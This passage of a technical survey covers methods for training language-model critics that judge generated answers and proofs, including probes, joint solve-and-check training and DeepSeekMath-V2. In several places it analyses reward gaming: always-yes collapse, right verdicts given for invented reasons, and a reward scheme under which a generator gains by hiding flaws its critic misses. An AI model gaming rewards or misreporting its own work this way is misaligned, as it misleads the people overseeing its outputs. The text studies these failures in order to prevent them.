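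ℓ<sub>True</sub> = log Σ exp(logit of each variant)

and ℓ<sub>False</sub> does the same for "False". The score equals the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If the variants of "True" have a total probability of 0.30 and those of "False" 0.10, the score is 0.75, and the remaining 0.60 on other tokens doesn't count. The cost is one extra pass over the prompt. The score provides no explanation.

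Phalod tested this on five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model's answer was the option with the highest average log-probability. The rival confidence score was that option's probability after a softmax over the options. The table gives the AUROC of both scores with the default prompt.

| Model | Science questions: average log-probability | Science questions: "True" | TruthfulQA: average log-probability | TruthfulQA: "True" |
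|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The "True" score was clearly better on the ARC-Challenge science questions for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. On TruthfulQA, only Qwen-7B showed a clear gain. Wording also mattered there, as Qwen-1.5B's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.62 with a prompt to audit the answer.

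We can learn little about self-checking from the two weakest models' results on the science questions, because both got about 28% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The DeepSeek model was trained to reason at length, which this test didn't allow.

Average log-probability is also a weak baseline. The summed log-probability comes from the same pass as the average, and on TruthfulQA it had a higher AUROC than the "True" score for all five models. Ren and colleagues found the reverse with PaLM 2. The difference may be partly because Phalod compared the listed options with each other, which removes some of the question's effect on the raw probabilities.

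On the science questions, the "True" score did better. If at most 10% of the answers given are allowed to be wrong, Qwen-7B could answer 46% of the questions using the "True" score, 33% using the sum and 1% using the average. But for Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B, the sum gave a lower error rate averaged over all thresholds, even though its AUROC was lower. That comparison isn't entirely fair to the "True" score, because the sum was also used to choose the answers it scored, and these may have been more accurate.

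### A written critic in the same weights

The same model can also write a critique before giving its verdict. The score is then either the probability of "True" or "Yes" at the end, or the average verdict across several sampled critiques. Because the prompt alone switches the model from answering to judging, the system still keeps only one network in memory.

A critic that writes out its check can do work the generator skipped, such as redoing a multiplication or recalling how long the bridge took to build. A probe has only the activations computed while the answer was being written. But the written critic uses the same weights as the generator, so it may repeat the generator's error, giving 1933 as the opening year, and approve the answer.

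Writing a 600-token critique of a 300-token answer triples the amount of text the model has to write, and averaging five such critiques adds 3,000 tokens. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, left written critics out of their comparison because they judged that the resources needed to train and run them were of a different order of magnitude from those needed for single-pass critics. However, a written critique can name a fault that a person or program can check. A later section covers how to train a critic to find real faults.

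### Reading all the candidates together

The critics described so far judge one candidate at a time. Kim and colleagues built a critic that reads up to 64 candidates for the same maths problem together, so it can use agreement between them as evidence without having to choose the most common answer.

The generator finishes its solutions and gives a short final answer for each. The critic takes the last layer's internal states at the tokens of these answers and adds a marker showing which candidate each came from. One transformer block then simultaneously combines these states across all candidates, within each candidate, and only among candidates with equivalent answers. Transformers are poor at exact counting, so the researchers also supply the share of candidates that gave the same answer. A simple head turns the result into a score, and the critic averages over equivalent answers before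 the final step, so "1/2" and "0.5" receive the same score. A separate program must decide which answers are equivalent, and this is straightforward for maths but harder for prose.

The main tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. When the critic picked the best of 64 answers to AIME problems, the calibration error of its score for the chosen answer was 0.075, compared with 0.301 for a probe like the one Zhang and colleagues used. Choosing the highest of many scores favours answers whose scores are too high, so a probe can be overconfident about the answers it selects even if it is well calibrated on average. The same critic trained on single candidates had an error of 0.316, no better than the probe's, so the improvement came from comparing candidates rather than from the more elaborate head alone.

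The joint critic improved accuracy in choosing among 64 answers by about 6% over the strongest methods that score candidates separately, even when those methods added up the scores of matching answers. In one example, only one of 16 candidates was right. Adding up scores ranked the right answer low because no other candidate agreed with it, but the joint critic did not. That is encouraging for cases such as the bridge, where most sampled answers are 1933, but the researchers tested the critic only on maths.

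A second version scores intermediate answers while the model is still writing all 64 solutions, and stops everything once one score passes a threshold. On competition maths, it matched the best accuracy of the separate critics in less than half the time, measured in tokens generated per solution. The critic adds little computation, but the system has to generate 64 solutions in parallel, so this version makes most sense where the system would generate many candidates anyway.

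### Sharing a network or keeping two

A critic that shares the generator's network gets *h* without extra computation. A separate critic of the same size doubles the memory needed and has to process every candidate from the start. But a separate critic can be smaller than the generator, and training it can't damage the generator.

Damage is possible when both tasks train the same weights. The combined loss is

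loss = generator loss + λ · critic loss

where λ sets how much the critic's loss counts. Training computes a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases, and then moves the weight the opposite way. Suppose the generator's loss has a gradient of 0.3 for some shared weight, and the critic's loss has a gradient of −0.5. The generator's loss alone would lower the weight. With λ = 1, the gradients add up to −0.2, so training raises it and makes the generator slightly worse. With λ = 0.1, the sum is 0.25, and the weight moves the way the generator needs, though less far.

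Stopping the critic's gradient removes the conflict. The head computes

*s* = σ(*w* · stop(*h*) + *b*)

where stop(*h*) has the same value as *h*, but training treats it as a constant. The critic's loss still adjusts *w* and *b*. It no longer reaches the weights that produced *h*, so the generator learns exactly as it would without a critic. The price is that the head can use only the information that the generator's own training happens to leave in *h*. If an arithmetic slip leaves no usable trace there, the critic's loss can't teach the network to keep one. The head also has to keep adjusting for as long as the generator's training changes *h*.

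With a frozen generator there is no conflict to remove, so Shelmanov and colleagues could add their head without changing the generator's output. But the head fits one version of one model. When they trained a head for Google's Gemma 2 on text that Mistral had written, its score on biographies fell from 0.46 to 0.44. They recommend new training data for each new model.

Learning to predict text can also help a critic judge solutions, as Cobbe and colleagues found with theirs. Their generator was a separate network, so they did not measure how learning to judge affects a generator. They kept the two apart because the generator could be trained only briefly. After two passes through the problems, its solutions started to become less varied, which gives a critic less to choose from. The critic's training mix, by contrast, repeated each human-written solution 100 times.

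Separate weights don't make the critic independent of the generator. Cobbe and colleagues' critic started as a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3 model. They suspected that familiarity with the generator's way of writing helped the critic judge the answers. But the copy also inherited any false associations the generator had.

### Matching the design to the situation

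The costs below are for each answer and exclude training.

| Situation | Design | Extra cost | What it can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator is fixed, its internal state is readable, and there are labelled answers to similar questions | Probe | Almost none | An intermediate answer that is probably wrong |
| Long factual answers mix true and false claims | Uncertainty head | About 5% more time, plus splitting the text into claims | A doubtful claim |
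| The builder is training the generator and wants a running score | Scalar head in the same network, with the critic's gradient stopped if the generator gets worse | Almost none | The place where the score drops |
| There are no labelled answers for training, only a few for testing | Probability of "True" | One pass over the question and answer | Nothing beyond the score |
| The critic needs far more training than the generator can take | Separate network with a scalar head | One pass through a second model, which also takes up memory | The place where the score drops |
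| The system already generates many candidates, and a program can tell which answers match | Multi-sequence critic | Little beyond the candidates | The candidate most likely to be right |
| A mistake is expensive, and someone needs a reason to act on | Written critic | Often more text than the answer itself | A stated fault, which may itself be wrong |

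## Labelling answers and training the verdict

Most critics learn from examples of right and wrong answers. The generator itself is usually the best source of examples, because the critic will have to judge its answers. The builder then needs a reference check to label them.

### The procedure

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, repeat these steps throughout training:

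1. The current version of the generator answers a batch of questions several times each. With 128 questions and eight attempts, this gives 1,024 candidates.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and labels the candidate right or wrong.
3. The program discards candidates that are malformed, far too long or without a single final answer. It also discards questions that the generator got wrong every time.
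4. From the rest, it picks 128 candidates spread over many questions, half of them right and half wrong.
5. The model judges these candidates, and training rewards the verdicts that match the labels.

The last step uses reinforcement learning. The model judges each candidate eight times, and training compares each judgement's reward with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

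Suppose a verdict earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, and six of the eight verdicts match. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so matching verdicts get an advantage of 0.58 and the others get −1.73. Training makes judgements with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. A probe or scalar head can fit its score directly to the same labels, so it doesn't need reinforcement learning.

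### When the label is wrong

Reference checks make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checks used in training. Programs that compare maths answers almost never accept a wrong one, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of right ones. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of these rejections to differences in language, format and notation. Software tests tend instead to accept wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the software repair tasks sampled.

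Random mistakes do limited damage. If a check accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, a candidate with probability *P* of being right gets the label "right" with probability

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) · *P*

Suppose the labelling program marks a tenth of right answers as wrong, at random, and never marks a wrong answer as right (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.1). A critic that fits these labels perfectly gives 0.9 to an answer that is certainly right. Its scores are all 10% too low, but they still rank candidates correctly. Systematic mistakes are worse because the critic can learn them. If the program accepts only an exact match with "1937", it marks "It opened in 1937" as wrong, and the critic learns to reject full sentences.

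Some builders have no known answers. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) labels the generator's most common answer right and its least common answer wrong, and trains on equal numbers of each. On a set of competition maths problems, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's verdicts on its own solutions from 54% to 86.5%. The method works when the most common answer is usually right. In the bridge example, where seven of the ten samples give 1933, it would teach the critic that 1933 is correct.

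### When the examples come from another generator

As a generator trains, its mistakes change. Examples sampled from its current version are called on-policy data, and Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on them makes a difference in *Trust, But Verify*. They trained some models to check their own fresh solutions and others to check the same number of solutions collected beforehand from a separately trained model. Both groups solved problems about equally well, but the second group was much less accurate at checking. Because the collected solutions came from a fully trained model, the test shows the harm of training on solutions unlike the model's own, but not whether older solutions are worse because of their age.

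A critic can also miss a larger share of wrong answers when the generator improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a critic that, without access to known answers, rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's.

### A critic that always says "correct"

If a generator gets 90% of its answers right, a critic that approves everything is 90% accurate, so a critic trained on all the answers may learn to do little else. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, it may learn to reject everything for the same reason. With equal numbers of right and wrong examples, either strategy is only 50% accurate.

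But balancing changes what the score means. A critic trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers gives 0.5 to an answer when it has no evidence either way. If the generator is right 90% of the time, that answer's actual chance of being right is 0.9. The builder has to correct for this before reading the score as a probability.

Balanced examples also can't protect a critic whose own score is the generator's reward, because when the two share weights, the model can raise its reward just by approving more answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls this always-yes collapse, which a later section covers further.

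### A critic that learns only which questions are hard

The question alone is often enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes to predict this from a model's internal state before it had written any answer. A critic can likewise base its score on the question and ignore the candidate answer.

Suppose a generator answers an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, then answers a hard one ten times and gets it right once. A critic gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one. Its scores are perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.90. But it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score, so it is useless for choosing among them.

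The critic can still judge by the question alone when the batch has equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the example, ten of the twenty answers are right, but nine of those ten belong to the easy question. Spreading the examples over many questions stops the critic from memorising a few questions, but the critic can still learn to recognise hard ones. A stricter rule is to take one right and one wrong answer from each question, so that the question alone doesn't help predict whether an answer is right.

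That rule excludes every question the generator always gets right or always gets wrong. Chen and colleagues already drop the questions it always gets wrong, reasoning that these are usually beyond the model and teach it little. But this group includes any question to which the generator confidently repeats the same wrong answer, and the critic most needs to catch those errors. A builder who drops such questions from training should at least keep some for testing.

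*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) removes problem difficulty from a probe's input by subtracting the average internal state over all attempts at a problem, which leaves only the differences between attempts. It also keeps all attempts at a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data, and computes AUROC separately for each problem.

The signal that remains after such controls can be modest. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on models that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. Features of the question predicted much of what the probe predicted. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of pairs. On a second set of questions, it did so in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer committed to a result earlier than the right one, but in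 only 52% of the others. So the probe may have mainly detected how early an answer committed to a result. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), a score based on records of past attempts beat the model's stated confidence by 0.08 in AUROC, and by 0.05 with difficulty held constant.

Difficulty also affects written verdicts. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as critics and found that they accepted fewer right answers on harder problems, but how often they rejected wrong answers had no consistent link to difficulty. A critic that relied only on difficulty would also have rejected more wrong answers on hard problems, so these critics were not relying on difficulty alone.

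### Right answers from bad reasoning

To simplify 16/64, a generator might cross out both sixes and write 1/4. The answer is correct, so a program that compares only final answers labels the whole solution correct. But the method is invalid, since it would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways to reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and includes the 16/64 example. The most common in the paper's sample was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. Another is the "miracle step", in which the right answer suddenly appears after working that doesn't lead to it. The researchers asked their 4-billion-parameter model for answers without any working. For 83% of the problems with miracle steps, the right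 answer was among the model's 64 most likely guesses, compared with 63% for the other types. They suspect that the model had memorised some of the answers.

Larger models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested leading 2025 models on 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. The rate of right answers with faulty reasoning ranged from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions because of how the questions were chosen. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) found that often 20% to 40% of solutions with a right answer contained an arithmetic error or inconsistency.

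A label based only on the final answer is correct if users need only that answer. If they rely on the working, or the critic has to judge unfinished solutions, the label trains the critic to approve bad steps. The builder can also check the working, but this leaves fewer examples. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training*, checking only the answer kept about 78% of solutions in the first round, and adding checks on the reasoning reduced this to about 52%. Even then, a solution passed the arithmetic check by default if the program found no expressions to test.

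### Rewarding solving and checking together

A builder can also use these labels to train a single model both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. Three recent methods do this, but the evidence for them comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters, mostly on maths problems with known answers. It is uncertain how much they would help a larger model or one answering other kinds of questions.

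Liu and colleagues' method, RISE, rewards solving problems and checking solutions in the same training step. The model first writes several solutions to each problem. A right answer in the required format earns 1, a wrong answer in that format earns −0.5, and a solution that breaks the format earns −1. The model then sees some of these solutions again, with the scoring rules, and has to write a short critique and predict the score. The prediction is scored by the same rules, so if a solution scored −0.5, predicting −0.5 earns 1 and predicting 1 earns −0.5. The solutions and critiques update the same weights, whereas Cobbe and colleagues kept the solver separate from the verifier.

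The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks. The last column is the accuracy a critic would get by calling every RISE solution wrong, calculated from the share of problems that RISE solved.

| Model size | Problems solved with RISE | Checking accuracy after training only to solve | Checking accuracy with RISE | Calling every solution wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
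| 3 billion | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

RISE's large gain in checking accuracy could come from rejecting more solutions, since most of them were wrong. At 1.5 billion parameters, RISE was slightly less accurate on average than a critic that rejected everything. On AIME, this model solved 2.9% of problems and checked its solutions with 85% accuracy, while rejecting them all would have given 97%. The comparison is a little unfair to RISE, because its critic also had to distinguish wrong answers from badly formatted ones.

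There was also a real improvement in checking. On an easier benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 54.6% of problems and checked its answers with 75.9% accuracy, far better than it could have done by always approving or always rejecting. The two larger models also did clearly better than they would have by rejecting every answer. The models trained only to solve had checking accuracies just above the share of problems they solved, as would a critic that approved almost every answer.

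Average solving accuracy was 0.4 to 1.2 points higher when the models were trained to check answers as well as solve problems than when they were trained only to solve. By default, the researchers used one checking task for every eight solving tasks, and checking accuracy kept rising as they increased the share of checking tasks.

### One reserved token as the verdict

A RISE critic has to write a critique for every solution. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead reads the verdict from the probability of a single token just after the solution ends. This token stands for "correct" and is one that is in the model's vocabulary but never appears in ordinary text.

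The method starts from the usual reinforcement learning objective. After reading a question and a solution, the model gives a one-token verdict *z*. The reward *r*(*z*) is 1 if the verdict is true and 0 otherwise. Let π(*z*) be the model's probability for *z*, and π₀(*z*) the probability under a reference copy from before training. Training maximises

Σ π(*z*) · *r*(*z*) − β · Σ π(*z*) · log(π(*z*) / π₀(*z*))

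The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference copy, and β sets its strength. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, gives the best possible π:

π(*z*) = π₀(*z*) · exp(*r*(*z*) / β) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of π₀(*z*) · exp(*r*(*z*) / β) over all tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

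*r*(*z*) = β · log(π(*z*) / π₀(*z*)) + β · log *Z*

*Z* would normally be a problem, because computing it requires knowing which verdict is true. But only one token earns the reward, so

*Z* = 1 + π₀(true verdict) · (exp(1/β) − 1)

Yang and colleagues use β = 0.1, which makes exp(1/β) about 22,000. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the reserved token's log-probability under the reference copy is about −23, a probability of about one in ten billion. *Z* is then about 1.000002, and its logarithm is nearly zero. The same holds for wrong solutions if the token for "incorrect" is equally rare. An ordinary word such as "Yes" wouldn't work as well. The researchers put the probability of common tokens in this position below exp(−9), and at that limit the leftover term β · log *Z* would be 0.13.

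The log-probability under the reference copy also hardly varies between solutions, so a constant *c* can replace it and the system doesn't need to run the copy. The score becomes

*s* = β · (log π("correct" token) − *c*)

For a perfectly trained critic, *s* is 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones. So instead of running reinforcement learning on verdicts, the researchers add a squared error to the generator's usual loss:

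critic loss = average of *w* · (*s* − label)²

The weight *w* balances right and wrong solutions without discarding any. In a batch of *N* solutions, with *N*<sub>right</sub> right and *N*<sub>wrong</sub> wrong, each right solution gets *w* = *N* / (2*N*<sub>right</sub>) and each wrong one gets *w* = *N* / (2*N*<sub>wrong</sub>).

If *c* = −23 and the model gives the token a log-probability of −15 after a solution, then *s* = 0.1 × (−15 + 23) = 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the critic accepts the solution. If 768 of the batch's 1,024 solutions are right, each right solution has a weight of 2/3 and each wrong one a weight of 2. This solution therefore adds 2/3 × 0.2² ≈ 0.03 to the sum if it is right, and 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 if it is wrong.

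Even for a score of 1, the token's log-probability only has to rise to −13, a probability of about two in a million. The generator will therefore almost never write the token by accident, and learning to judge answers hardly interferes with learning to solve problems. When the researchers instead used standard training to predict the correct verdict token, which pushes its probability towards 1, the generator's rewards fell markedly. A β of 0.05 would also be too small, because the token's target probability for a score of 1 would be about 5%.

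Yang and colleagues measured self-judging with an F1 score, defined as the harmonic mean of accuracy on right solutions and accuracy on wrong ones. A critic that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones scores 72%. One that accepts everything scores 0, which makes their results easier to interpret than RISE's. The Qwen model scored 79.6%. The same model scored 49.2% when it was trained only to solve and then asked to judge its solutions in writing. Another 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.6%, and a 3-billion-parameter one scored 72.5%. A separate critic with 72 billion parameters scored 80.0% on the Qwen model's solutions. Average solving accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2 points. The main version also added the critic's score to the generator's reward, but leaving that out barely changed the Qwen model's F1 score.

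Results were weaker outside maths. On general reasoning questions, the F1 score of a 4-billion-parameter model stayed between 65% and 70% during training. A small language model, rather than a program, labelled these answers, and the researchers suspect that its errors partly explain the weaker results. They also note that the 4-billion-parameter model was worse at these questions to begin with.

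### Training only to check

Chen and colleagues asked whether learning to solve maths problems makes a model better at checking solutions, and vice versa. They trained some models only to solve problems and others only to judge their own solutions, following the five steps at the start of this section. Each model trained for 1,000 steps. They then tested how well the models checked solutions written by a different model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and how well they solved problems from six benchmarks.

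| Model size | Checking: before training | Checking: trained to solve | Checking: trained to check | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training the smallest model to solve problems barely changed its checking, while training it to check improved its checking by 17 points and also produced a slightly better solver. The researchers saw the same pattern in this model's verdicts on its own solutions. But the asymmetry may shrink with size. At 7 billion parameters, training to solve improved checking by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to check.

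A model can learn to solve problems without ever earning a reward for solving one. Chen and colleagues think this happens because it learns to notice and correct its own mistakes while it works. To test this, they gave models the start of a solution to each of 1,545 problems, into which GPT-4.1 had inserted errors. The models trained to check recovered and reached the right answer more often than those trained to solve. Checking may also be practice at solving, since one way to judge an answer is to work through the problem again. The models trained to check also wrote shorter solutions, which at 7 billion parameters were about a quarter as long as those of the model trained to solve.

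Alternating between training to solve problems and training to check answers worked better than either alone for the smallest and largest models. The largest solved 40.3% of problems with alternation, compared with 38.9% after training only to solve and 37.2% when every step mixed both tasks, as in RISE. The 3-billion-parameter model did about as well with training only to check as with alternation. The gains are small, and the added checking phases need extra computation.

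## Training a critic that writes out the faults it finds

The training methods in the last section start from a known final answer, which many tasks don't have. A proof problem gives the conclusion in the question, so every candidate proof ends with it and a program has nothing to compare. Take this attempt to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even: "An odd number has the form 2*k* + 1. The sum is (2*k* + 1) + (2*k* + 1) = 4*k* + 2, which is even." The conclusion and the algebra are correct, but using the same *k* for both numbers assumes they are equal, so the proof covers 7 + 7 and not 7 + 9.

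A critic head could give this proof a score of 0.2, but a reader couldn't tell from the score whether the critic had detected the repeated *k*, and the generator wouldn't get a specific fault to fix. A critic that writes out the faults it finds can point to the repeated *k*, and the reader can then check it, which is usually easier than finding the fault.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The simplest way to train a written critic is to reward it for matching an expert's score and ignore its written analysis. Suppose a mathematician gives the proof above a score of 0. The critic also gives it 0, but claims that the proof fails for negative numbers. That fault doesn't exist, since 2*k* + 1 covers negative odd numbers too. The critic still earns the full reward, so training makes such analyses more likely.

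A critic's verdict can contradict its written reasons. In one example from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), the right answer to a counting problem was 48 and the candidate answer was 54. An untrained critic gave the verdict "incorrect", but in its written feedback it calculated 54 and called the answer correct.

Discarding critiques with wrong verdicts removes only some of the bad reasons. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave a small model the known solution, had it write critiques, and kept those with the right verdict. When people checked 30 critiques from each of two sets, they found 24 accurate in one set and 23 in the other.

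The problem remains in much stronger models. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested critics on 888 model-written proofs, mostly of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts had written out the errors in these proofs. The researchers first counted every rejection of an invalid proof as correct, then counted only those where the critic's reasons agreed with the experts'. Under the stricter count, the share of invalid proofs correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of the model's rejections of invalid proofs had wrong or incomplete reasons.

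### How DeepSeek trained its critic

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs and judges them. They collected 17,503 contest problems, with a preference for olympiads and for recent problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts were short and often wrong. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs:

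- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap.

The critic reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives one of the same three scores. Reinforcement learning rewards it for getting close to the expert:

score reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

A critic that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 therefore earns 0.5. An analysis that breaks the required format earns nothing.

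This reward has the weakness described above, so Shao and colleagues added a second critic, which they call a meta-verifier, to check the first one's criticism. Experts rated some of the first critic's analyses, and the second critic learned to give the same ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it names are wrong, and 0.5 if only some are. If every named fault is real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it describes something inaccurately or its score doesn't fit the faults. The researchers then trained the first critic further with

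critic reward = score reward × rating of the analysis

In the odd-number example, a critic that gives 0 and names the repeated *k* as the fault earns 1. It earns 0 if it names negative numbers instead, and 0.5 if it names both.

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the first critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second critic gave these ratings, and training had rewarded the first critic for high ones, so the first critic may have partly learned what the second critic rates highly.

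The second critic also doesn't penalise missed faults. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that finds nothing wrong, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score reward discourages such an analysis, by giving 0 for approving a proof that an expert scored 0.

Kong and colleagues found some evidence that rewarding good reasons can also improve verdicts. They trained one critic on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, the first rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones and the second 72.1%, a difference of fewer than five proofs. The two accepted almost the same number of valid proofs. Their checking model also had an easier task than DeepSeek's second critic, because it could compare the critic's reasons with an expert's written analysis.

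A named fault can be real but too minor to justify rejection. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs and was too strict in 94 of these cases, often treating conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. A second critic therefore needs to check how serious a fault is as well as whether it exists. DeepSeek's second critic checks severity by comparing the score with the faults.

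### Paying the generator to admit a flawed proof

After training the critic, Shao and colleagues used its score as the reward for a generator. The generator could improve a proof when the critic pointed out a flaw. But when they asked it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even where the separate critic easily found flaws.

They therefore trained the generator to follow each proof with a self-analysis in the critic's format. The reward for the whole response is

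reward = 0.76 · *P* + 0.24 · (1 − |*S* − *P*|) · *M*

where *P* is the critic's score for the proof, *S* is the generator's own score for it, and *M* is the rating of the self-analysis, given on the same scale as before. The table shows the reward in six cases.

| Critic's score for the proof | Generator's self-analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores it 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| 0.5 | Scores it 0.5 and names the real faults | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
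| 0.5 | Scores it 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | Scores it 0 and names the real faults | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | Scores it 0 but invents the faults | 0 |
| 0 | Scores it 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for not reporting it, and a much higher reward for repairing the proof. This gives it an incentive to look for flaws before it finishes.

The model should also report a flaw that the critic might miss. Suppose the critic gives only 0 or 1, and *p* is the chance that it gives 1. Claiming that the proof is correct earns *p* on average. Scoring the proof 0 and naming a real fault earns 0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*), which is more whenever *p* is below 0.5.

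When *p* is above 0.5, however, the generator does better by not reporting the flaw. If the critic reliably accepts a certain kind of flawed proof, the generator earns 1 for calling it correct and only 0.76 for pointing out the flaw. The reward trains the generator to agree with the critic, so the critic's accuracy limits how honest the generator's self-analysis can be.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

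As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and experts took longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues first had the critic suggest faults for people to review, and later automated the process:

1. The critic writes several independent analyses of each proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the second critic gives several assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
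3. The program takes the analyses with the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis has a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. Proofs that fit neither rule go to an expert or are left out.

Suppose the critic writes eight analyses of a proof and the program requires two valid ones. Five find nothing wrong and three score the proof 0. If the second critic confirms two of those three by majority vote, the proof gets the label 0. If it confirms only one, the proof goes to an expert or is dropped from the data.

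The repeated analyses help when the critic detects a fault only some of the time. If it detects a fault one time in five, and its attempts are independent, at least one of eight analyses will catch the fault 83% of the time. But if the critic never detects the fault, it approves the proof in every analysis, the program labels the proof 1, and the next critic learns to approve it too.

The automatic process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

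### Competition results and who graded them

DeepSeek reported the results below for the final generator, which also did the checking during its proof searches. IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad, CMO is China's national olympiad, and the Putnam is a North American undergraduate contest.

| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, 6 problems | Experts | 5 solved, 83.3% of points |
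| CMO 2024, 6 problems | Experts | 4 solved and 1 partly solved, 73.8% of points |
| Putnam 2024, 12 problems | Experts | 11 solved, 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | DeepSeek's experts | Better than Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
| In-house set, 91 problems | DeepSeek's critic | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
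| IMO shortlist 2024, 31 problems | DeepSeek's critic | Proofs improved with more rounds of revision |

The IMO and CMO scores were at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. The model reached its scores with a very large search, which started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. The experts graded only the proof with the highest critic score. The proofs of the solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the generator usually identified real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that the self-verification worked, though it covers only 24 contest problems.

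The last two results are weaker evidence because the generator had been trained to score highly with this line of critics. A flawed proof would count as correct if the critic missed the flaw, and the generator had more opportunity to learn such flaws than GPT-5 or Gemini did. Later critics still miss flaws. On Kong and colleagues' benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score when critics were also graded on their reasons, but it rejected only 55.8% of invalid proofs for the right reasons.

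### Rewarding only faults that an outside check confirms

DeepSeek's second critic is still a language model, whereas *RLAC* (2025) uses a reference check to decide the critic's reward. The generator writes an answer, and the critic names one thing in it that is likely to be wrong. If the check confirms the fault, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

An answer is fully correct if it passes even the check most likely to expose it. So instead of running every possible check, the method trains the two models towards opposite goals:

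max over generators, min over critics: average of *R*(answer, check)

where *R* is 1 if the answer passes the critic's chosen check and 0 if it fails. The critic searches for the weakest point, and the generator tries not to leave one.

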